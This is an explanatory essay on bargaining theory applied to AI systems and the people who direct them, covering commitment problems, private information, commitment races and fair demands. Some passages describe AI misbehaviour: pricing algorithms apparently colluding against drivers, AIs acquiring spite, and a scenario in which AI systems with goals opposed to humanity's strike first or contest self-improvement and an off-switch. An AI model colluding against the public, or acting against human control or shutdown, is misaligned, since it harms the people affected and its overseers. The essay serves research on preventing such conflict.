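# How bargaining failures among AI systems, and among the people who direct them, could lead to futures nobody wants

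## What is a bargaining failure, and what makes a future one that nobody wants?

A bargaining failure is an outcome that is worse for every party than some agreement they could have reached. Many wars are bargaining failures, as are long strikes, arms races and overfished seas. Economists and political scientists have studied them for decades among people, firms and states. More recently, some AI researchers have begun to ask whether AI systems, acting for themselves or for the people who direct them, will fail in the same way with far more at stake. They also ask whether the long-run future could turn out worse than anyone involved would have chosen.

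### A fight over 100

Suppose two parties, A and B, contest a prize of 100. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.6, the winner takes everything, and each side loses 10 in the process. Fighting is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. Those values add up to 80, so a fight wastes 20. If they divide the prize instead, A does better than in a fight when A's share is above 50, and B, who gets the rest, does better when A's share is below 70. Every split in between is better for both than fighting, and the width of that range equals the 20 that a fight wastes.

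This is a bargaining problem because several agreements would benefit both parties, but they disagree about which to choose. A would like a share close to 70, and B would like A to settle for something close to 50. The disagreement point is what each gets if they reach no agreement, here 50 for A and 30 for B. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Going from the fight to a 60–40 split is a Pareto improvement, but going from 60–40 to 65–35 is not, because it leaves B worse off. A bargaining failure occurs if A and B end up fighting even though both would gain from an agreement.

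Whoever wins the fight, some outcome without a fight would have been better for both parties. If A wins, A ends up with 90, more than any split in the range would have given, and B ends up with −10. But if B had handed over the whole prize at the start, A would have 100 and B would have 0. The same point is central to Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political science article whose model this example follows. In Fearon's version, A wins with probability p, the two sides' costs are c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> (as fractions of the prize), and the peaceful range runs from p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>. The result needs three assumptions: there is some true probability of victory, even if the parties' estimates of it differ; neither side likes gambling for its own sake; and the parties can divide the prize finely enough. Fearon thinks none of the three is especially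 strong.

The phrase "could have reached" is somewhat ambiguous. A 60–40 split may be physically possible, and both parties may prefer it, even though neither trusts the other to stick to it. Fearon still counts the split as a missed bargain and treats the lack of trust as part of the explanation. That seems right, because if "could have reached" meant "could have reached given everything that went wrong", there would be no failures left to explain.

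The formal study of these situations begins with *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), which considers two people with "the opportunity to collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way" and sets the value of no cooperation at zero for each. Nash's bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences, and Nash thought it reasonable to expect such people to agree, so the model has no bargaining failures. Disagreement would also do little harm, since in the simple case Nash treated, neither person can affect the other without consent. A and B are in a worse position because each can harm the other if talks break down.

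It was Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that put this nastier kind of bargaining at the centre of the subject. Schelling held that most conflicts are bargaining situations, in which what one side can get depends on what the other decides and both want to avoid the most destructive outcomes. Interests are completely opposed only in special cases such as a war of extermination. This was less obvious than it sounds. In a later preface Schelling recalled a visit from John Strachey, a Marxist economist and former British defence minister, who confessed that until reading the book he had thought of conflict and common interest as separable things. Thirty-five years after Schelling, Fearon asked what stops rational leaders from finding the deal that spares them a war, and argued that most of the standard explanations never addressed the question. (Fearon's own answers turn on what the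 parties hide and on promises they cannot bind themselves to keep.)

Two research agendas then applied the subject to AI. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, started from Fearon's puzzle and argued that the losses from failed bargaining may grow enormously with the power of the parties, and that machines may differ from states in how well they can make binding promises, rewrite themselves and predict one another. Later the same year, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, proposed a field to help people and machines find joint gains. They objected in part that machine learning had become known for chess, Go and two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss and the players have nothing to cooperate about. Even in the simplest case, where two players have two options each and rank the four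 possible results, the overwhelming majority of the 144 distinct games contain some common interest.

### Bad for whom?

Taken strictly, a future that nobody wants is a bargaining failure on a very large scale, in which every party would trade the outcome for an alternative that was open to them. It need not involve violence. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two charitable funds with $10,000 each to give away. Both value work against global warming at 2 units per dollar, and each values cleaning the streets of its own town at 3. Whatever the other fund does, each gets more of what it values by cleaning its own town's streets, so each does that and ends up with 30,000 units. If both had given to the climate, the combined $20,000 would have been worth 40,000 units to each. Both funds would prefer that result, even though clean streets in two towns is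 not a terrible outcome.

Many bad outcomes lack this property. Suppose B backs down and A takes all 100 without a fight. B has lost everything, and a bystander may find the result unjust, but nothing has been wasted and no alternative would suit A better. The outcome is bad by B's values but not by A's. Real disagreements about the state of the world often look like this. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), an essay series partly written with Fin Moorhouse, lists moral views on which the present is a catastrophe, for different reasons: the spread of atheism, falling birth rates, more than 70 million abortions a year, restrictive immigration policies, the destruction of ecosystems, capitalism. People who hold one of these views would welcome some of what others lament. No single trade could fully satisfy them all, although there might be trades that leave everyone somewhat happier.

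Bargaining can even succeed at someone else's expense. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that after petrol stations in Germany adopted pricing algorithms, profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. The paper treats this as likely evidence of collusion between the algorithms. Drivers paid for the sellers' gains, and better bargaining among the sellers would only have left drivers worse off. So whether to recommend that AI systems learn to cooperate depends on which kind of bad future one wants to avoid.

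Negative-sum competition leaves all participants worse off than they would be under an available alternative. When good values are a handicap, competition hurts the people who hold them but may suit the winners.

### Rich, peaceful and mediocre

A future can also be comfortable and still fall far below what was possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time are wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings suffer very little. Most people would probably picture an ideal world this way, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that it might contain only a small fraction of the value of the best achievable futures.

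A "mediocre" future is therefore mediocre compared with what could have been, and life in it may or may not be better than it is today. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare futures with one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A "near-best" future has at least 90% of that value, and a "mostly-great" one has at least 50%. They define these percentages using gambles. For example, the best future is more than twice as good as another if a 50-50 gamble between the best future and near-term extinction is better than getting the other future for certain. MacAskill roughly estimates that humanity has a more than 80% chance of surviving the century, and that if it does, we should expect the future to have less than 10% of the achievable value.

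One reason a future could achieve so little of the possible value is scale. A galaxy full of flourishing lives could be billions of times more valuable than a civilisation that stays in one solar system, at least on views that count additional happy lives as additional value. The inhabitants might also make mistakes they never notice, such as treating digital minds as property when they deserve better, or aiming at contentment when what matters is achievement and understanding (or the reverse).

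Someone with less demanding standards could reply that if people are free, prosperous and living as they wish, there isn't much left to complain about. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss this reply at length and concede that their position is not intuitively obvious. It implies that a 60–40 gamble between the best future and extinction is preferable to many futures that seem wonderful, even if those futures were guaranteed. Anyone who would reject that gamble has a reason to doubt that common-sense utopia is worth so little. Unlike the arithmetic of the fight over 100, the claim that rich and peaceful futures could be mediocre depends on contestable moral premises.

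Whether such a future is one that nobody wants depends on what its inhabitants want. Suppose A and B split their prize of 100 into 60 and 40 and live in peace, when they could have turned it into 10,000 by working together. If both would have liked the 10,000 but they never managed to arrange it, they have suffered a bargaining failure, even if their lives are pleasant. If neither cares about anything beyond the first 100, they have what they want, and only someone with other values will consider the result a loss.

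### Who is doing the bargaining?

So far, A and B could have been anyone. When AI systems act on behalf of others, bargaining has at least two layers, one among the systems and one among their principals (the people, companies or states they act for). A failure can arise in either layer or in both.

Suppose two states each direct a perfectly obedient AI system. If the states fail to agree on how to split what they are bargaining over, and they order an attack, their systems will carry it out. The failure then lies with the people, since the AI did what it was told. More generally, Hammond and colleagues point out that aligning AI agents with different actors does not prevent conflict if those actors' interests diverge. The systems don't have to be especially autonomous either. Clifton notes that catastrophic failures could also occur among people who use narrow but powerful AI tools.

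In another version, both states would gladly have taken a 60–40 split, but they left the negotiation to their AI systems. A's system commits to demanding 65 and B's to demanding 45. Either demand alone would have been acceptable to the other side, since 65 leaves B with 35 and 45 leaves A with 55. Together the demands total 110, more than the 100 available, so the systems fight. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, an essay from the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, calls a conflict "unendorsed" if it results from decisions that none of the human principals would approve on reflection. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI with the full range of human abilities.) Developers might be able to prevent unendorsed conflicts by changing how they build the systems, whereas a purely human quarrel calls for diplomacy.

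AI systems that pursue their own goals are a harder case. If two such systems destroy resources they both wanted, they have failed to bargain, just as states do. But a spiteful system might value the other's losses for their own sake, and then there may be no outcome that both would prefer to fighting. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore separates conflict that is bad by the systems' own standards from conflict that is bad by ours. People could lose everything in either kind of conflict. Better bargaining skills would help only where the systems have something to gain from peace; otherwise someone has to prevent the spite from developing.

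Dafoe and colleagues call the two layers "vertical" and "horizontal" coordination. Vertical coordination means getting a system to do what its principal intends, while horizontal coordination means getting several principals and their systems to reach arrangements that serve them all. Even when vertical coordination succeeds, most of the horizontal problem remains.

### Miscoordination and conflict

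Parties can also fail to achieve a goal they share, and Hammond and colleagues reserve the word "miscoordination" for this case. In an experiment they use as an example, two AI driving systems had the same goal of letting an ambulance through. One was trained on the American convention of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and the other on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

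In the same scheme, conflict is a failure among agents whose goals partly differ. Hammond and colleagues use the word for any outcome off the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes from which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, so a depleted fishery counts as conflict, just as a war does. This definition is slightly broader than a bargaining failure, because an outcome can be off the frontier even when only one party would gain from a change. Where the parties can share the gains, as with money, the two ideas are the same.

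Miscoordination and conflict are worth separating because they should respond differently to progress in AI. When agents have identical goals, one can announce a plan and the rest can follow, since none has a motive to lie or deviate. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect miscoordination to fade as systems get better at communicating and at modelling each other. They don't expect the same of conflict, which may get worse as agents with opposed interests become more capable.

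Recent evidence suggests that the hopeful half of that prediction is a little too simple. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), one project manager and eight programmers, all copies of the same model, built software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the sepsis detection rate was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for software that a single copy wrote alone. For the two weakest models, the gap was about 5 points or less. On another task, though, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, so there was no clear trend with capability. Agents tended to stay within their assigned piece of the work even when they saw a danger elsewhere. Adding a group chat did not reliably help, but combining a written safety specification with one agent in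 charge of overall safety did.

This is an imperfect example of miscoordination, because the researchers had set a safety target and a cost target that no software could meet together. The teams' software was therefore cheaper as well as less safe, and it was judged against the balance that a single agent would have struck. Still, the agents had no conflicting interests, and they coordinated poorly even though they could talk to each other.

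Even a very small difference in goals can produce a conflict. In another example from Conitzer and Oesterheld, two AI agents jointly provide a service, and each picks a quality from 0 to 7 for its own part. The service is only as good as its worse part. Both agents care about that overall quality, but the one that picks the lower number also gets a bonus of 4, which they split if they pick the same number. If both pick 7, each scores 9. An agent that drops to 6 while the other stays at 7 scores 10. Each agent has the same incentive to undercut the other at 6, at 5 and at every level above 0, so both end up picking 0 and scoring 2. On a longer scale, the bonus can be made arbitrarily small relative to the quality both agents care about, and they still end up at 0. Announcing a plan does not help them as it would help the drivers, because each agent would still gain by undercutting any number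 above 0 that the other had promised to pick.

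## Why would rational parties fight or waste what they could share?

In the fight over 100, any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting. If A and B both know this, it is hard to see why they would ever fight. Fearon calls this the central puzzle about war and rejects two common answers to it. The first is that A expects to gain from fighting, but A would gain more from a 60–40 split. The second is that no world government stops A from attacking. That explains why A can fight, but not why A would want to when fighting would leave it 10 worse off than that split.

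A more promising answer is that A and B disagree about who would win. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.8 and B puts its chance at 0.6. A will refuse anything below 70 and B anything below 50, so no split of 100 satisfies both. But perfectly rational parties with the same information should arrive at the same estimate, so at least one of them must know something the other doesn't. (Fearon finds it entirely plausible that two sets of generals could also study identical facts and reach different conclusions, because war is complicated, but he classes this as bounded rationality, meaning limits on people's ability to reason.) A and B could then pool their information, agree on the odds and save the 20 that a fight would waste. A full explanation therefore has to include what stops them from doing so.

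Fearon ends up with two explanations that he finds convincing, private information that its holder has reason to misrepresent and commitment problems, and one that he doubts, a prize that cannot be divided. Clifton (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, extends the list. It covers agents that maximise expected utility, which means that they choose whatever has the best average result by their own values and beliefs. Such agents can end up with a wasteful outcome for these reasons:

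- One party has private information and cannot or will not disclose it.
- The parties cannot commit to a peaceful settlement.
- They cannot divide the prize, and they have no binding lottery to decide who gets it.
- They settle into an inefficient equilibrium. In an equilibrium, each party's strategy is the best reply to the other's, but a different equilibrium might suit them both better.
- They miscoordinate. A peaceful equilibrium exists, but they misjudge each other and follow plans that don't fit together.
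- One party fears that the other will punish it for being open to cooperation.

Clifton considers the last of these implausible and thinks that parties who manage to coordinate at all will rarely settle on a bad equilibrium. That leaves miscoordination as the remaining main cause, alongside private information and commitment problems. The two AI systems that demanded 65 and 45 of the same 100 miscoordinated in this sense. (Unlike Hammond and colleagues, Clifton uses the word even when the parties' goals differ.)

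There is an informal argument that the list is complete. Suppose the parties have no private information, can make promises that depend on each other's promises, and can draw lots together. A 2010 theorem by Kalai and colleagues then implies that any efficient outcome that gives each party more than it could secure alone can be an equilibrium. So if every equilibrium is wasteful, at least one of those conditions must fail. If an efficient equilibrium exists and the parties still waste something, they have either settled into a worse equilibrium or reached no equilibrium at all.

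### One final offer

Suppose A doesn't know how strong B is. A strong B would win with probability 0.6 and a weak B with probability 0.2, and a fight still costs each side 10. Fighting is then worth 50 to a strong B and 10 to a weak one. A makes one final offer, which B accepts if it is at least as good as fighting. Only two offers make sense for A:

| A offers B | If B is weak | If B is strong |
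|---|---|---|
| 50 | B accepts and A keeps 50 | B accepts and A keeps 50 |
| 10 | B accepts and A keeps 90 | B fights and A can expect 30 |

If q is the probability that B is weak, the low offer is worth 90q + 30(1 − q) to A, which is more than 50 whenever q is above one third. At q = 1/2, A can expect 60 from the low offer, so it accepts an even chance of war. That choice is rational even if war follows. A larger loss from fighting would make A more careful. If a fight reduced A's payoff by 30 instead of 10, A would make the low offer only when q was above one half.

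A learns nothing if B simply says it is strong, because a weak B would say the same, since being believed would raise its share from 10 to 50. Fearon proves a more general version of this: if B loses nothing by speaking, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war stays the same. To convince A, B has to do something that a weaker or less determined party would not want to do. Actions that create a real danger of war, such as mobilising troops, work well for this, so trying to prove resolve can start a war.

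In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect because the German government expected Russia to bluff. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

Parties sometimes hide their strength instead. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. It was willing to compromise and might have won better terms by correcting the Russians' estimate. But the Russians had no reason to believe boasts, and revealing its war plan could have ruined the plan.

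A model with a single take-it-or-leave-it offer can represent many longer negotiations. *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?* (Fey and Kenkel, 2019) studies disputes in which only one side has private information and the talks don't change what a war would be worth. It shows that a wide range of bargaining procedures, however elaborate, lead to the same risk of war and the same division as some take-it-or-leave-it offer. If a weak B and a strong B settled on different terms, the one with the worse terms would copy the other. All the types of B that settle must therefore get the same deal, and the rest fight. The paper also finds that ultimatums did not make war significantly more likely in records of past crises.

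None of this predicts which disputes will end in war. At q = 1/2, A makes the same low offer to a weak B and a strong B, so whether there is peace depends on which one A faces. *War Is in the Error Term* therefore argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and likens explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads.

### Waste that no procedure can remove

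If a mediator had proposed an even split, A could not have gambled on a low offer. But *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that even well-designed procedures cannot always prevent waste. The theorem concerns a seller who owns an object and a buyer who may want it. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but knows only a range of possible values for the other. The ranges overlap, so it is uncertain whether a sale makes sense. If both are free to walk away and no outsider subsidises them, no bargaining procedure can guarantee that a sale happens exactly when the buyer values the object more.

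The buyer and seller need a reason to state their values honestly. Suppose each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. A buyer who values the object at 80 is tempted to claim 60, because a lower claim may reduce the price and loses the sale only if the seller's value is between 60 and 80. To remove this temptation without losing any worthwhile sale, the procedure has to give the buyer, on average, the whole gain from the trade. The seller is tempted to overstate their value for the same reason, and would also have to receive the whole gain. That gain averages 16.7, counting cases with no worthwhile sale as zero. Both can receive it only if an outsider contributes another 16.7.

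Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure produces a sale only if the buyer's value is at least 25 above the seller's. A simple rule achieves this. Each party names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. A seller with a value of 30 will ask for 45 and a buyer with a value of 50 will offer about 42, so they miss a gain of 20. Under this rule the parties miss 44% of all worthwhile sales, but these are the least valuable ones and make up only 16% of the possible gains.

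Myerson and Satterthwaite themselves give an exception to the theorem, in which each side has only two possible values for the good and a fixed price makes trade efficient. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that the theorem also depends on assuming, roughly, that an extra unit of money is worth the same to people however much they have. If the parties dislike risk strongly enough, they may be able to trade efficiently.

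War also differs from a sale in that A and B know for certain that some deal is better than fighting. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, find that the effect of uncertainty depends on what the parties are unsure about. If both know that A would win with probability 0.6 but neither knows the other's costs, both do better with a 60–40 split than by fighting, whatever those costs are. But under a procedure that always keeps the peace, a party cannot expect better terms because it cares more about the prize or minds war less.

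Uncertainty about strength is more dangerous. In the example with a weak or strong B, a procedure that always avoids war has to give a strong B at least 50. It must give a weak B just as much, because a weak B could pose as a strong one, so A gets at most 50. If A fights, it can expect 70 against a weak B and 30 against a strong one, or 30 + 40q on average, where q is the chance that B is weak. This is more than 50 when q is above one half. In that case, no procedure that leaves A free to walk away can guarantee peace. When q is between one third and one half, A risks war only because it controls the final offer, and a mediator could keep the peace.

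### Promises that B will want to break

Now suppose A and B know everything about each other, but B is getting stronger. A would win a fight with probability 0.6 today and 0.2 next year. By then B could get 70 by fighting, so A could expect at most 30 from a settlement. Fighting today is worth 50 to A. Both would prefer a permanent 60–40 split to fighting, but B will want to reopen the deal once it is stronger. Unless B can commit to keeping the split, A attacks now. Fearon points out that A has this reason to attack even if it doesn't expect B to attack next year, because the peace it would have to accept then is worse than fighting today.

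B could try to compensate A in advance. Suppose the prize yields a tenth of its value in the first year. B can give A all 10, and next year A can get at most 28 of the remaining 90, for a total of 38, which is still less than 50. B could also limit its own growth so that A's chance of winning fell only to 0.4. A could then get as much as 50 next year and might be willing to wait. Fearon sees something like this in classical European diplomacy, where states that gained territory were expected to let others make compensating gains.

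In this simple version, leaving aside payments in advance, A is sure to fight if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than 20 percentage points, the two sides' combined costs. The same rule applies to surprise attacks. If A would win with probability 0.75 by striking first and 0.45 if B struck first, A needs at least 65 to keep the peace and B needs at least 45, which together exceed the 100 available. Fearon doubts that this alone has caused many wars. Europe's leaders in 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of striking first, yet they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. More plausibly, an advantage for the attacker narrows the range of workable deals and makes other problems harder to solve.

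Sometimes the thing in dispute would make whichever side holds it stronger. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands from Finland, which refused partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that such disputes have the same cause as preventive wars and surprise attacks: a large, rapid shift in power that one side cannot credibly promise not to exploit.

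Powell also argues that indivisible prizes really pose a commitment problem. If A and B cannot split the prize, they can draw lots and give A a 60% chance of getting all of it. The draw is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, so both prefer it to fighting. But if A loses the draw, it has nothing and could still expect 50 from fighting. The lottery works only if the loser can bind itself to accept the result. Fearon argues that most disputed prizes are easier to divide than they look, because the parties can usually pay each other or bring in other issues.

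Commitment problems seem to explain some wars better than private information does. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. After a few years of fighting, both sides usually have a good idea of each other's strength and resolve, so ignorance doesn't easily explain why they keep fighting. In Powell's account, Britain became more willing to fight as it learned more about Hitler's aims, whereas in the one-offer model full information always leads to a deal.

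Peace can also be expensive to maintain. If A and B each had to spend 15 on weapons to protect a 60–40 split, they would keep only 45 and 25, and both would do better by fighting if war removed the need for those weapons. Powell treats this as a separate cause of war, one that is left out of simple models in which arms are free.

### Spite and a taste for risk

The calculations so far assume that A and B care only about their own share and are indifferent to risk. Clifton uses the term "conflict-prone preferences" for attitudes that make fighting more attractive, such as spite. Suppose each unit that B receives bothers A as much as losing half a unit of its own. Fighting now appeals more to A because it also hurts B, so A will not accept less than 56.7. If B is equally spiteful, A's share can be at most 63.3, and the range of acceptable deals shrinks from 20 to less than 7. If each cares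 as much about the other's loss as about its own gain, the only acceptable split left is 60–40, and both are indifferent between that and fighting.

A taste for risk has a similar effect. If A likes gambling enough to turn down a sure 60 for a fight that is worth 50 on average, the range shrinks to between 60 and 70. Both would still prefer a lottery with the same odds and no destruction, but they would need a way to enforce it.

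When the range is narrower, the other causes of war become more dangerous. In the one-offer example, A's spite alone lowers the probability at which A gambles from one third to one quarter. Clifton suggests that AI systems could acquire spiteful preferences from training that rewards them for beating opponents rather than for scoring well, since hurting a rival then helps as much as improving their own score. They could also acquire them from human data, by learning hostile reactions that people wouldn't endorse on reflection.

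### Would humans and AI systems go to war?

In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, Goldstein (2025) applies the bargaining model to AI systems that have roughly human-level power, can reason strategically and have goals that conflict with ours. Goldstein argues that private information and commitment problems would both be unusually severe between such systems and humanity.

The argument that information problems could cause a war between humans and AI starts from how hard it would be to predict the winner. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test does not translate into a probability of victory. The weapons might be new, there is no record of earlier wars of this kind, and developers don't fully understand how their systems reach decisions. But two sides can find a war hard to predict and still agree on the odds. If both gave the same side a 0.6 chance of winning, their uncertainty would not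 narrow the range of deals that both prefer to fighting.

Goldstein recognises this and gives further reasons to expect disagreement: AI systems may analyse evidence differently, people may be overconfident about machines they are used to commanding, and both sides have reasons to bluff. By Fearon's standard, the first two are limits on reasoning, so they fit awkwardly with Goldstein's assumption that both sides are broadly rational, but they may still matter. Rational leaders should lower their estimate of their chances of winning when an opponent who may have hidden strengths stands firm, yet Fearon knows of no clear case in which leaders did so. If human governments are this bad at learning about each other, there is little reason to expect them to do better with an unfamiliar kind of opponent. But people can run thousands of tests on an AI system before it is in a position to fight, which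 no state can do to a rival's army. How much this helps depends on whether the system behaves the same way outside the tests.

Goldstein also thinks humans and AI systems would struggle to limit a war between them. Human enemies have sometimes spared cities or refrained from using certain weapons because each side had something similar to lose. AI systems may have no cities or civilians, and their data centres may be in our cities. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Goldstein calls this a commitment problem, but on Clifton's list it is closer to miscoordination, since neither side would want to break a limit it expected the other to respect. Fearon's view that a few parties could easily solve such problems by talking is a little too optimistic here, because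 a side planning total war would also promise restraint, hoping to get 0.3 instead of 0.1. One of Goldstein's suggested remedies is to give AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica, so that there is a border to respect.

The argument about shifting power is stronger. AI systems tend to improve with more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and they may increasingly improve themselves. Humanity would then be in A's position, with a reason to act before its chances got worse. The AI systems would in turn have a reason to strike before humanity did. A slow shift would be less dangerous, because the rising side could make up for the other side's small losses as they happened.

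But people have more control over this shift than A had over B's growth, at least at first. They build the systems and supply the computing power, so they could cap the systems' capabilities, as Goldstein recommends, provided that rival developers did the same. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise over whether AI systems may improve themselves, because even limited permission shifts power. That may be too pessimistic, since Fearon found that bargaining over a source of power leads to war only if the smallest possible concession sharply changes the odds of winning. The parties could ration computing power in small amounts, although an off-switch is harder to divide because it either works or doesn't.

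Very fast growth also weakens the case for using this model. Goldstein sets aside AI systems that are much stronger than humanity, because they would lose almost nothing in a war and so would have little reason to bargain. If AI systems went quickly from too weak to fight to too strong to need a deal, a war between roughly equal powers might be possible only for a short time. That would make this kind of war less likely without making people any safer.

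## What happens when both sides commit early or disagree about what is fair?

Binding promises would remove several of the reasons why A and B might fight. If B were gaining power, it could promise never to reopen a deal, and both sides could promise to accept the result of a lottery. But they could also bind themselves to demands, and two binding demands may add up to more than there is to share. Clifton argues that even strong powers of commitment and disclosure would not remove this danger, because parties will sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to.

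### Racing to commit

Suppose A and B can each demand 60 or 40 of a prize of 100. They split the prize evenly if both demand 40 and destroy it if both demand 60.

| | B demands 40 | B demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 40 | 50 each | A gets 40, B gets 60 |
| A demands 60 | A gets 60, B gets 40 | Both get nothing |

If A locks in a demand for 60 and B learns of it before choosing, B must choose between 40 and nothing, so B takes 40. (B would also take 1 if A had locked in 99.) Committing first therefore gets A 60, compared with 50 from an even split. B can work this out too, so B also wants to commit first.

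*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) compares early commitment to Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins. If both drivers do it at the same moment, they crash.

What each party knows when it chooses matters more than which one chooses first. If A commits on Monday and B commits on Tuesday without having heard about it, they might as well have committed at the same time. In a 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Each AI needs some time to verify what the other has done, and by then both successors are locked into demands that can't both be met.

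Suppose A thinks B will demand 60 with probability p. Demanding 60 is worth 60(1 − p) to A, and demanding 40 is worth 40p + 50(1 − p), so A expects more from demanding 60 whenever p is below 20%. At p = 10%, for example, A expects 54 from demanding 60 and 49 from demanding 40. If B is equally optimistic about A, both demand 60 and get nothing.

Each made a sensible choice given its estimate, but the estimates were badly wrong. With accurate estimates, the game would be much safer. One side might reliably demand 60 and the other 40. Or each might demand 60 one time in five, and then they would clash only 4% of the time and get 48 each on average. In *Taboo "equilibrium"*, an essay published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni doubts that powerful AIs would know each other this well. They would have to extrapolate from earlier, lower-stakes dealings, and each may since have changed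 its mind about how the others think.

Making a clash less damaging can leave both sides worse off if they respond by demanding more. Suppose two demands of 60 left each side with 30 instead of nothing. Demanding 60 would then be the better choice whenever the chance of the other side demanding 60 was below 50%. If each side demanded 60 half the time, they would clash in a quarter of cases and get only 45 each on average, less than when a clash left them with nothing.

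People play games like this too, and they rarely end in disaster. Kokotajlo thinks this is because reputation usually restrains them. Someone who hands their lunch money to a bully, for example, can expect to lose it again the next day. AI systems may have less reason for restraint. Unlike people, they could bind themselves by rewriting their own code, and they might find it easier to prove that they had bound themselves. Some would be too strong for their victims to retaliate, and some might not expect to meet anyone else who would learn from their weakness. Kokotajlo argues that the stakes justify much more work on preventing disastrous commitments, without claiming that they are the default outcome.

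Promises to pay can also backfire. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) describes an earlier result by Jackson and Wilkie about players who can promise each other money depending on a game's outcome. Some games have an efficient equilibrium when nobody can make such promises, but may have only inefficient ones when everyone can make them simultaneously and without limit. This happens because each player uses promises to tilt the game in its own favour, which leaves everyone worse off.

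### Why not back down?

A could try a more flexible commitment, demanding 60 but settling for 40 if B turns out to have locked in 60. If B uses the same policy, both back down and they split the prize evenly. But if B knows that A will back down, B can lock in a firm demand for 60 without risk. A flexible party therefore gets 50 against another flexible party and 40 against a firm one. A firm party gets 60 against a flexible one and nothing against another firm one. These are the payoffs in the table above, with "flexible" in place of 40 and "firm" in place of 60. A will still prefer to be firm if it thinks B is less than 20% likely to be firm.

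Looking before committing has the same drawback. In an example from DiGiovanni, Alice and Bob bargain through computer programs, and Bob can inspect Alice's program on a trusted server before he chooses his own. Alice suspects that anyone who looks plans to adapt to what he finds, so her program demands more if Bob has looked. Bob can avoid a fight by looking, but he will probably get a worse deal, so he may prefer to commit without looking and risk a fight. DiGiovanni argues that neither looking first nor backing down is guaranteed to prevent such clashes, but does not think that they are inevitable or that the risk is always rational to take.

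Clifton suggests that parties could prepare several layers of commitments, so that if their first demands clash, they turn to a second bargaining procedure, and then to a third. This may help, but a party that expects the other to be accommodating at the second stage has less reason to be moderate at the first. (Safe Pareto improvements, another kind of failsafe, try to reduce the damage from a clash without giving anyone a reason to demand more.)

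*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) argues that committing to a fair demand and refusing anything less works for A only if B does the same or adjusts to A's choice. A has no guarantee of either, since B may refuse to adjust just as A does.

Fair demands are still safer than greedy ones. Suppose A can also demand half, B will demand either 40 or half, and the two sides share anything left over. If A demands half, it gets 55 when B demands 40 and 50 when B demands half. If A demands 60, it gets 60 in the first case and nothing in the second. A therefore does better on average by demanding half if there is more than a one-in-eleven chance that B will insist on half. Even a modest number of parties insisting on equal shares can make greedy demands the worse choice. DiGiovanni likewise expects fair demands to be more common than aggressive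 ones, and thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall.

### Is there any hurry?

Kokotajlo worries especially that AI systems will commit before thinking things through, because waiting could let others commit first. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve (2025)* replies that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) has no need to rush. On this view, a party loses its advantage only when it looks at the other's commitment, so it can think for as long as it likes if it doesn't look. The essay is about parties that are far apart and learn about each other through simulation, but rivals on the same planet may have real deadlines.

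The essay also proposes milder punishments for a clash. Suppose A and B each claim 51. A cuts B down to the 49 that A's claim leaves over, then destroys another half unit of B's share for every unit by which A ends up short of its own claim. B does the same to A, and each ends up with 47. By the same rule, two claims of 60 would leave each side with 20. That is much better than getting nothing, but it also makes claiming 60 worthwhile for any p up to one third, rather than only up to one fifth.

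The essay's writer found a possibly fatal flaw within days. A party might decide to give in to anyone who had locked in an ultimatum without knowing the party would give in, reasoning that its decision could not have encouraged that ultimatum. If enough parties reason this way, ultimatums become worthwhile again.

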